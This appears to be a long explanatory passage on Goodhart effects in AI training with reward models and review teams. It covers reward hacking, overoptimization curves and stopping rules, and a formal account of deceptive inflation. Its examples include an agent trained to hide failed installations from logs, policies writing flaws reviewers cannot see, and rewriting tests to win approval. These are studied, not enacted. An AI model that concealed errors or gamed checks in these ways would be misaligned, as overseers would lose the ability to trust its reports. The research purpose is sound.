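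Errors that depend on quality do much more damage when extreme errors are common. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which lower quality makes very large errors more likely, and selecting for the score drives quality to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which quality falls without limit, even though the errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of a team's errors would miss this.

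A KL penalty doesn't necessarily help. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to the initial policy and being no more useful. It can do this by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. The two open reward models they tested seemed mostly free of such extremes, and they note that a reward with an upper limit rules the problem out. Approve-or-reject verdicts and ratings from one to seven have such a limit, but a reward model's score often does not, so extreme errors are more likely to come from the reward model than from the team's verdicts.

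### Random and systematic errors in training

With approve-or-reject verdicts, noise consists of random false approvals and false rejections. Suppose the team approves 90% of sound programs and 25% of flawed ones, regardless of the program's other features. A sound program then receives 0.65 more reward on average than a flawed one, compared with 1 for a perfect team. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of training that flawed outputs eventually die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as the difference is positive, noise affects only how long the flawed outputs take to die out.

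Actual training runs are finite, and their results are less tidy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, versus 75.9% with clean training, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Training can teach the policy to exploit or sidestep errors that follow a pattern, but random errors give it nothing to learn.

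In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and, with a fixed probability for each problem, reversed the test results for all its answers at once. At rates up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score when trained without reversals, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They drew new reversals each time the model saw a problem, which they acknowledge doesn't represent persistent blind spots.

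*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors in a critic's guidance. The setting is automated model search, in which an AI system looks for a good way to build a predictive model from a table of data. In each of eight rounds, the system picks one of 96 configurations and tests the resulting model on held-out data. A critic's assessment of the results so far guides the next pick, and the system keeps the best configuration it has found.

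To imitate a bad critic, the researchers took a sensible search procedure and replaced some of its picks. Random replacements lowered AUC by less than 0.005, even when they replaced every pick. (AUC measures predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Deliberately bad replacements also did little harm until they made up about 60% to 90% of picks, depending on the dataset. A random pick still helps the search explore and can't displace a better result, but a misleading one usually wastes the round. A real critic can also mislead the search. With a small Llama model as the critic, the search did worse than random picking on seven of eight datasets, in one case by 0.245 AUC.

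Only part of this applies to review teams. The search measured every configuration independently of the advice, so bad advice could waste a round but could not make a bad configuration look good. In a review team, the critic's errors affect the score itself, so selection favors outputs that the critic overrates. Random picks also did little harm in the search, partly because even ideal guidance would have gained less than 0.01 over random search. Du and colleagues suggest that other systems may also tolerate random errors better than systematic ones, but they leave training on preferences to future work.

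### Cues that go along with quality

Length and a confident tone can both raise a team's verdict, and at first they may be useful signs. Knowing a subject tends to make people's answers both more correct and more confident, so the two go together. In a hypothetical example, a model gives equal numbers of confident and hesitant answers, and 80% of the confident ones and 50% of the hesitant ones are right. Keeping only the confident answers raises accuracy from 65% to 80%. But training the model to sound confident about everything may change only the tone of its answers, leaving accuracy at 65%.

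This is causal Goodhart. Choosing among existing outputs relies on the correlation between tone and correctness, but training can break that correlation by changing the tone alone. The correlation can also break partway along a causal chain. Sound code passes its tests, and passing tests leads to approval, but a policy that rewrites the tests can get approval without sound code.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built an artificial version of a tone cue by training models on arithmetic with a checker that approved any answer that was correct or contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to open its answers with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. But once every answer earned full reward, the reward no longer drove improvement. The model's accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, according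 to Gupta and Joshi.

When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between words to the behavior that tended to accompany each one before training. Rewarding a word also rewards that behavior, which was harmful in the case of "python".

Milder forms of causal Goodhart are hard to distinguish from noise using a plot of scores, because in both cases the score rises faster than quality and the gap widens steadily. Gao and colleagues say the two would behave similarly in their data. Having a new team judge the same outputs can separate them. A lucky score will tend to fall back toward the output's true quality, but a score that rests on a confident tone will stay high if the new team responds to the same cue. A developer can also test for this by editing the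 cue without changing the content. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained against an AI checker of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers.

### Is selecting for noise really Goodhart's law?

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that Goodhart's law should not include the regressional category, which describes only how imperfect measurement leads to imperfect choices. The post uses the example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest candidate probably won't be the best player, but if taller players are better on average, height remains as good a guide among very tall people as it was before. Height was an imperfect measure from the start, and optimizing for it has not made it worse.

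The objection is right that noise alone doesn't make optimization harmful, at least when extreme errors are rare. In the example with equal variances, expected quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score, however high the score. But the score becomes a poorer guide for choosing among the top-scoring outputs. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all outputs and only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because the top scores lie close together while the noise in them still varies widely. The post mentions this drop but says the category probably wasn't meant to describe it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, and a drop of this size is at least a partial collapse.

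A developer who knows how noisy the team's verdicts are can calculate how far noise alone should make quality fall short of the scores. A larger shortfall, or quality that falls as scores rise, is evidence of something other than ordinary noise.

### Where noise leaves the remaining errors

Noise favors some outputs over others. In another invented example, short and long programs have the same average quality and a quality variance of 1, but the noise in their verdicts has a variance of 1 for short programs and 3 for long ones. Long programs are then about four times as likely to score at least 3 points above average. The long programs that score this high are on average 0.97 points better than the mean, compared with 1.75 for the short ones. A developer who keeps the top scorers will end up with mostly long programs, and they will be worse than their scores suggest.

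This advantage comes from picking winners after a single verdict. It fades when training averages over many verdicts, because the noise adds nothing to a long program's average score. A reward model trained on too few verdicts can preserve a lucky one by learning to score similar outputs highly, and the policy may then exploit that error. Fresh verdicts would tend to correct it, but their noise would favor other outputs. This fits a calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which regularly retraining the reward model leaves the regressional part of the loss unchanged.

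With approve-or-reject verdicts, uneven noise can turn into a bias. If the team approves 40% of flawed long programs but only 10% of flawed short ones, a flawed program gets more reward on average if it is long. The policy can learn this difference in averages even if each verdict is unpredictable.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 programs had flaws, and the team approved five of those 20. If each flawed program had the same 25% chance of approval, a second, independent review by the same team would catch 3.75 of the five on average, but it would catch none if all five lay in the joint blind spot. If the errors were pure noise, they would be scattered, the same team would catch most of them on another day, and a new training run would leave different ones behind. Errors will keep clustering where neither the person nor the assistant looks only if the verdicts are repeatedly wrong about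 the same kinds of output.

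## Extremal Goodhart: outputs unlike those on which the team was tested

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores leads to outputs for which the tested relation between score and quality no longer holds. A review team can be reliable on every kind of output the developer tested and repeatedly wrong about another kind. Suppose a developer has the team review a few hundred of the initial policy's programs and finds that the team's verdicts track quality well. That result holds for similar programs, but training changes what the policy writes.

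### Two ways a tested relation can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and change in regime. In model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but the developer's model of it is too simple. In machine learning, for example, a developer might fit a simple curve to data because the more complicated terms are small in the observed range. Selection then moves toward values where those terms are large.

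For a review team, the missing term might involve length. In an invented example, the fraction of flaws the team misses is 0.05 plus the square of the program's length in thousands of lines. The team misses 5.25% of flaws at 50 lines and 6% at 100 lines. A developer who tests those two lengths and draws a straight line through the results will expect a miss rate of 12% at 500 lines, but the team misses 30%. If reviewers also give long programs higher marks for looking thorough, training will push the policy toward writing them.

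In a change of regime, the developer may know exactly how the score relates to quality in the tested region, but a different relation applies past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. In their simplest formula, the goal (here, quality) equals the proxy (the score) plus a constant that changes at the boundary. Quality can therefore drop suddenly at the boundary even if it rises with the score on both sides.

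A critic that can read only a limited amount of text has such a boundary. If a program exceeds the limit and the critic sees only the first part, a critique that finds no problems provides no information about the rest. Human reviewers also have a boundary, since they can correct the policy only while they know things it doesn't. Recchia and colleagues suggested that such knowledge was the source of people's advantage in earlier experiments. Once the policy writes about matters reviewers don't understand, they may have little choice but to follow the assistant.

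More testing on ordinary outputs can in principle help with model insufficiency, but the number of tests required makes it impractical. In the example, the developer would need nearly 15,000 known flaws at each length for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5.25% miss rate from a 6% one. If the problem starts at a boundary, more tests below it won't help, because they don't show what happens above it.

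### How quality rises and falls with distance

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this pattern in 2022, tracking quality as a policy moved away from its starting point. In their experiments, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human reviewers, and its score served as the gold standard of quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout, which would have cost far too much with human reviewers.

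They measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With the initial policy's average gold score set to zero, these curves fit the results for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

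Here *R* is the average gold score, α governs the initial gain, and β governs how strongly the gain fades and then reverses. Each method has its own values of α and β. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 outputs.

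| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence | Distance *d* | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of 60,000 outputs would do about as well as choosing the best of four. In the experiments, meanwhile, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so quality held up under more optimization. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for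 a similar amount of optimization, so a safe distance for one method can't be used as a limit for the other.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with almost four times the sponge's proxy score and a negative gold score. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model rated it above the sponge. That rating is presumably a mistake, but it counts as quality in the experiment.

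In Gao and colleagues' curve, the initial gain α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, which they attribute to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs become less like the reward model's training data. They thought their models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart.

The shape of the curve alone doesn't prove this, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that noise with frequent extreme errors can also make quality fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides better evidence for the extremal explanation. It reports the same rise and fall in ordinary best-of-*n* selection, but finds that quality keeps improving as *n* grows when a penalty is subtracted from the scores of atypical outputs. If lucky scores on ordinary outputs had caused the decline, this penalty should have helped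 much less.

The gold model's score counts as quality by definition, so these curves describe only what happens when a reward model scores outputs outside the range of its training data. A review team judging outputs outside the range on which it was tested could produce the same pattern, but then the team's verdicts would themselves stop tracking quality. The curves do not show how far a policy can go before that happens.

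### What later work confirms and revises

Researchers have since found similar curves in other settings. *RePO* (2025) describes a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper fits a curve of this type to GPT-4's judgments of the results, replacing KL divergence with a measure of how strongly the policy has come to favor preferred answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training directly on preferences can overoptimize the policy before it has seen all of its data once. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that choosing among more candidate actions increasingly favors those with scores that are too high.

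Quality doesn't always fall, though. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goal, the proxy and the environment in small artificial tasks and saw a drop in 19.3% of their experiments. They explain the drop geometrically. If we plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training first moves through the interior in the direction that raises the proxy, which also raises the goal if the two broadly agree. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lower the goal. So the relation between proxy and goal can reverse at the extremes even though neither reward function has changed.

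Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that quality under best-of-n selection follows one of four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. If the theorem always held, a developer who saw quality start to fall after a rise could safely conclude that the peak had passed.

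As stated, however, the theorem is too broad, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. In an invented counterexample, an output is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. A single output is good 40% of the time, the best of three 61%, the best of 50 only 5%, and the best of 1,000 63%. The single turning point does follow for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A developer can't assume this with a team that is good at reviewing some kinds of output and bad at others.

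Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the average gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of quality. Allowing more movement raises this ceiling until *K* reaches the logarithm. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy to anything better. Doubling the number of comparisons extends the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7.

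Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain from best-of-n selection grew almost exactly with the square root of log *M*, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But the experiments did not include the consistent mistakes that a review team makes in its joint blind spot. They also leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

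### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers usually use a KL penalty to keep outputs close to those they have tested. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise found no benefit from a KL penalty when they trained models against AI judges, and left it out (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

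Keeping the trained policy close to a weak initial policy also limits how good it can become, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, but loosening the penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy again. For such reasons, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports, some recent training recipes with rule-based rewards omit the penalty.

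KL divergence is an especially poor guide to rare errors. Suppose one in a thousand of the initial policy's programs contains a flaw that the team always misses, and training raises this to one in ten without changing anything else. The KL divergence is 0.37, less than the 0.64 that comes from choosing the best of four outputs, so a limit loose enough to allow ordinary learning would also allow this increase.

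Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty keeps improving quality if the reward's errors are rarely extreme and are independent of quality. They add that this independence probably doesn't hold in practice. It fails, for example, if long programs have more flaws and the team misses more flaws in them.

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate, even if that is far from the starting policy. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the output changes its score a lot. Their method therefore penalizes steep gradients during training, and it did better than a KL penalty in several experiments. They don't show that it prevents a policy from settling in a flat region where the reward is wrong. A joint blind spot could be such a region. If neither the person nor the critic thinks about symbolic links, they will approve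 a program that mishandles them, no matter how the policy varies the rest of the code.

Another option is to select less aggressively. In the robot study, choosing candidates at random with a preference for high scores was only modestly better than always taking the top one. The best degree of randomness also depended on the type of error in the scores.

### Stopping at the peak

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a stopping rule can avoid any drop if the developer knows an upper limit on how much the proxy and the goal differ. The guarantee no longer holds if the true difference exceeds the assumed limit. The rule worked in all their experiments, but it stops training as soon as continuing might reduce quality for at least one goal within that limit. On average, stopping this early lost between 10% and 44% of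 the reward, depending on the environment.

Khalaf and colleagues find the best stopping point with an algorithm that needs both proxy scores and true quality scores for a sample of outputs. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping when results on separate evaluations decline several times in a row. The evidence that this works better than watching the reward comes only from simulated training runs, whose declines follow Gao and colleagues' curves. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop, and the resulting policies beat those trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparison, so the result shows only that GPT-4 preferred those policies' outputs.

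Each method needs a more trustworthy measure of quality than the training signal. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold score. A developer who trains on a review team's verdicts may have no better measure than those verdicts. If the fault is in the reward model, fresh verdicts can show that quality has started to fall. But if the team itself has begun to approve bad outputs, its approval rate will keep rising after quality has peaked.

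Experience from earlier runs is only a rough substitute. *SimHack* (2026) compares 325 training runs on programming tasks and finds that the onset of reward hacking depends on the training recipe and chance, as well as the initial policy's tendency to hack. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and sampling more attempts per problem made it start sooner. A stopping point that was safe in one run may therefore be too late in the next, even with the same initial policy.

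### Testing again on current outputs

A developer can also move the tested region along with the policy, usually by collecting verdicts on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same and that each of *k* rounds continues from the last policy and covers an equal share of the distance. The final gold score then rises by β*d* log *k*. The second round adds 0.69β*d* and the fourth only 0.29β*d*.

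In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model supplying the labels. After one round, quality fell below the initial policy's level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed above that level at similar divergences, though gains had leveled off after the third round and some overoptimization remained. Training the reward model on all labels collected so far worked best.

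Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable approach. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but this often failed because a policy that had already gone too far was hard to recover. The formula may overestimate how well continuous training works, although it correctly predicts the diminishing returns.

Retraining fixes the reward model only where the new verdicts are right. In the example with long programs, the team misses 30% of the flaws in 500-line programs, and a reward model trained on its verdicts will learn to approve those flaws. The developer therefore also has to retest the team on outputs from the current policy whose flaws are known from another source. Experts with much more time could examine a sample, or contractors could insert flaws into the policy's latest programs, as McAleese and colleagues had them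 do with ChatGPT's code. Inserted flaws can at least show whether the team still reads long programs carefully.

Tests of the review team have to use current outputs. On a fixed set of answers, Liu and colleagues found only small differences between judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that did not, but in training only the judges that did not reason produced the familiar rise and fall. If experts examine 300 approved outputs and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approved outputs contain errors that the experts can detect. This figure applies to the policy at the time of sampling, and further training can make it obsolete.

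### Which errors this effect predicts

If extremal Goodhart is the main problem, false approvals should be rare early in training, while the policy's outputs resemble those in the original tests, and become common once the outputs differ enough. They should occur mostly in unfamiliar outputs, such as very long programs, or code that relies on a library neither the reviewer nor the critic knows well. The original tests would probably have missed such outputs. If one in a thousand of the initial policy's outputs is of a kind the team tends to approve wrongly, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none.

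The hole involving symbolic links doesn't fit this pattern. It is in a short, ordinary function that the team could have seen on its first day, and a test with known flaws of that kind would have revealed the blind spot. Extremal Goodhart can explain how a joint blind spot opens or widens during training, but not errors the team was already missing in familiar programs. To tell the two apart, a developer can test the team on equally subtle known flaws in outputs from the initial and current policies. A higher miss rate on the current outputs would point to extremal Goodhart, while equally high miss rates on both would mean the blind spot predates training.

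## What a model learns when reviewers see only part of what it did

Blind spots that reviewers had before training can still shape what a model learns. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early case in which people judged a robot hand from video. Some thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rated the wrong behavior highly.

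*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what a model learns from feedback under partial observability, where the reviewer sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. This is common when models act as agents. For example, ChatGPT can read web pages that the user never sees, and the user can still give its answer a thumbs-up.

### From what happened to how it looks

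A trajectory *s* is the full sequence of states a model's actions lead to, such as everything that happens on a computer while an agent installs software. The trajectory's return, *G*(*s*), is the sum of the rewards for each state. The goal is a policy π with a high true return, *J*(π), the average of *G* over the trajectories the policy produces.

The reviewer sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file. From it they form a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each trajectory *s*′ that might lie behind the observation. They then value what they saw at the average return they expect:

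$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose a log contains no message about one step of an installation. The reviewer thinks the agent is equally likely to have skipped the step, for a return of 1, or to have tried it, failed and hidden the failure, for a return of −5. The reviewer therefore values the log at −2 in either case.

When the reviewer compares two trajectories, Lang and colleagues assume that they choose *s* over *s*′ with probability

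$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where β measures how consistently they choose the option they value more. With β = 1, this is the rule that reward models usually assume.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the reviewer had seen everything. It fits a return function $\tilde{G}$ to them with the same formula, using $\tilde{G}$ in place of *G*<sub>obs</sub>. With unlimited comparisons, the developer would know every choice probability exactly. Each probability corresponds to only one difference in value, so the differences in $\tilde{G}$ must equal the differences in *G*<sub>obs</sub>. Training therefore recovers *G*<sub>obs</sub> plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy scores best.

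RLHF therefore favors the policy with the highest apparent return, *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π), the average of *G*<sub>obs</sub> over the policy's trajectories. Randomness in the reviewer's individual choices averages out, but the gap between *G*<sub>obs</sub> and *G* does not, because the same log and the same belief produce it every time. Showing the reward model the full trajectory doesn't help, since the model still learns from verdicts based on the log. Lang and colleagues point out that the same problem affects methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

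### Overestimation, underestimation and two ways to fail

For each trajectory, the overestimation error is the amount by which the reviewer's estimate exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Writing $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for the averages over a policy's trajectories, Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

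- Deceptive inflation: the reviewer overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better. That is, $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- Overjustification: the reviewer underestimates the policy less, but its true performance is worse. That is, $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

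Scott Emmons, a co-author, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification with a childhood chore in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024). In deceptive inflation, a child who has to clean the house but wants to play sweeps the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. In overjustification, the child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are watching television there, notice the work. The parents are better informed, but the cleaning takes longer and they can't watch in peace.

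The definition of overjustification also requires a loss of true return, because correcting an underestimate is usually welcome. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer actually believes, however unreasonable, and not on what the model knows or intends. For example, if opening the refrigerator convinced the parents that the whole house was clean, a policy trained on their approval would learn to open it.

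### At least one failure must occur

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that what happened fully determines what the reviewer observes. Let π* be a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return. Then, relative to π*, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

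The proof rests on one identity. A reviewer can't both overestimate and underestimate the same trajectory, so at most one of the two errors is above zero, and $E^+(s) - E^-(s) = G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

By assumption, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than π* and is worse. Its apparent return therefore exceeds its true return by more than is the case for π*. Applying the identity to both policies and rearranging gives

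$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If overestimation has risen, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation has fallen, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also worse.

The theorem requires that π* not have the highest apparent return, which rules out ties. If a worse policy looks exactly as good as π*, the reviewer may overestimate it more than π*, but this doesn't count as deceptive inflation because its apparent return is no higher. A looser version of the theorem in the appendix omits this condition and fails in such cases.

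### What the theorem means for false approvals

For answers that are simply right or wrong, these errors have a familiar meaning. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and suppose the reviewer is always certain, so that they value an answer they approve at 1 and one they reject at 0. The overestimation error is then 1 for a wrong answer that the reviewer approves and 0 for every other answer. Its average is the probability that an output is a false approval. In the same way, average underestimation is the probability of a false rejection, and the identity becomes

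$$\text{approval rate} - \text{accuracy} = \text{false approvals} - \text{false rejections}$$

with each term a share of all outputs. If a new policy earns more approval without being more accurate, the reviewer must be making more false approvals, fewer false rejections, or both.

An uncertain reviewer also fits the definition. If they give a wrong answer a 30% chance of being right, its overestimation error is 0.3.

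In the earlier example of 100 programs, the team approved five of the 20 flawed ones. If it also approved all 80 sound ones, removing the rejected programs raises the approval rate from 85% to 100% and accuracy from 80% to 94%, but raises false approvals from 5% to 6% of outputs. Although the model has improved, it meets both conditions for deceptive inflation relative to the initial policy.

This is one reason to choose the reference policy carefully. Lang and colleagues use a truly optimal policy. Emmons told Filan that the team had considered leaving the choice open but decided a poor choice could too easily change what the definition means.

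The theorem doesn't apply if the policy can always be right and the reviewer approves every right answer. A policy that is always right then has all its answers approved. A policy that gives some wrong answers can match that approval rate if the reviewer approves them too, but it can't exceed it, so training on verdicts alone doesn't favor wrong answers.

When a task is hard to do correctly, training can favor hidden errors over honest attempts. Suppose one policy's best honest attempts at a program work 80% of the time, and the reviewer catches every failure. Another policy always writes programs with a flaw the reviewer can't see, so it gets 100% approval while the honest policy gets 80%. With enough optimization, RLHF will produce the second policy, even though its programs are always wrong.

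### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that sets up software. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, then either stops or installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on the card. The reviewer sees only the log. If the agent adds an instruction that discards error messages, the log still shows a successful installation but shows nothing for a failed one.

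Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further *r*, because the reviewer would want to know. Let *p* be the chance that the CUDA installation succeeds.

When a log shows only the drivers, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Let *h* be the probability they give to a hidden failure and 1 − *h* the probability they give to stopping. Stopping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of 1 − 5 − *r*, so the reviewer values this log at 1 − *h*(5 + *r*). They value a visible failure at its true return of −4.

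Attempting the installation with and without hidden errors looks the same if it succeeds. The two policies differ only if it fails, which has a probability of 1 − *p*:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\text{hide}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\text{log}) = (1 - p)\,\big[5 - h(5 + r)\big]$$

Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

$$h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With *r* = 1, RLHF favors honest logging only if the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. This threshold is lower if the reviewer minds concealment more, and falls to 50% at *r* = 5. The chance of success does not affect it.

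The table shows the case in which *p* and *h* are both 0.5 and *r* = 1.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

RLHF trains the model to hide errors, even though logging them normally would be better. The reviewer is fairly suspicious and assumes a 50% chance that a log with no visible errors hides a failure, but still rates that log above one that shows a failure.

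A reviewer's suspicion can also distort training. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully and the reviewer is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop, with a true return of 1, but stopping leaves a silent log and so has an apparent return of −4.4. Attempting the installation has an apparent return of −2.9 with errors hidden and −2.5 with normal logging. Training with RLHF therefore leads the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail and log it normally, because a visible failure at least shows that the agent isn't hiding one. This policy is an example of overjustification and has a true return of −2.5.

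When *p* is below one third, stopping is the best choice, but RLHF will not lead the model to stop, however suspicious the reviewer is. If installation can succeed, hiding errors looks better to the reviewer than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same silent log as stopping and an attempt sometimes succeeds, which produces a log the reviewer likes much more.

The theorem needs a suitable reference policy. Emmons thought it would probably fail for an arbitrary one, and Filan suggested looking for a small counterexample as an exercise. The same numbers provide one if the reference policy is hiding errors. With a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, RLHF chooses normal logging, which is worse than stopping. The reviewer overestimates the reference policy by 0.54 on average and never underestimates it, but estimates normal logging exactly. Relative to this reference, the trained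 policy exhibits neither failure, even though it is far from optimal.

### Paying to reassure the reviewer

In the other installation example, the agent installs Python and can then stop, install NumPy (a Python library for numerical work) with default logging, or install it with verbose logging. Default logging records only a failed installation. Verbose logging also records a successful one, but the reviewer dislikes reading the long output.

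Counting from the point at which Python is installed, a successful NumPy installation is worth 5, or 5 − *r* with verbose logging, and a failure costs 1. Let *d* be the reviewer's belief that silence about NumPy means the agent installed it successfully. They value a silent log at 5*d*, and the apparent returns are

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\text{stop}) = 5d$$
$$J_{\text{obs}}(\text{default}) = 5dp - (1 - p)$$
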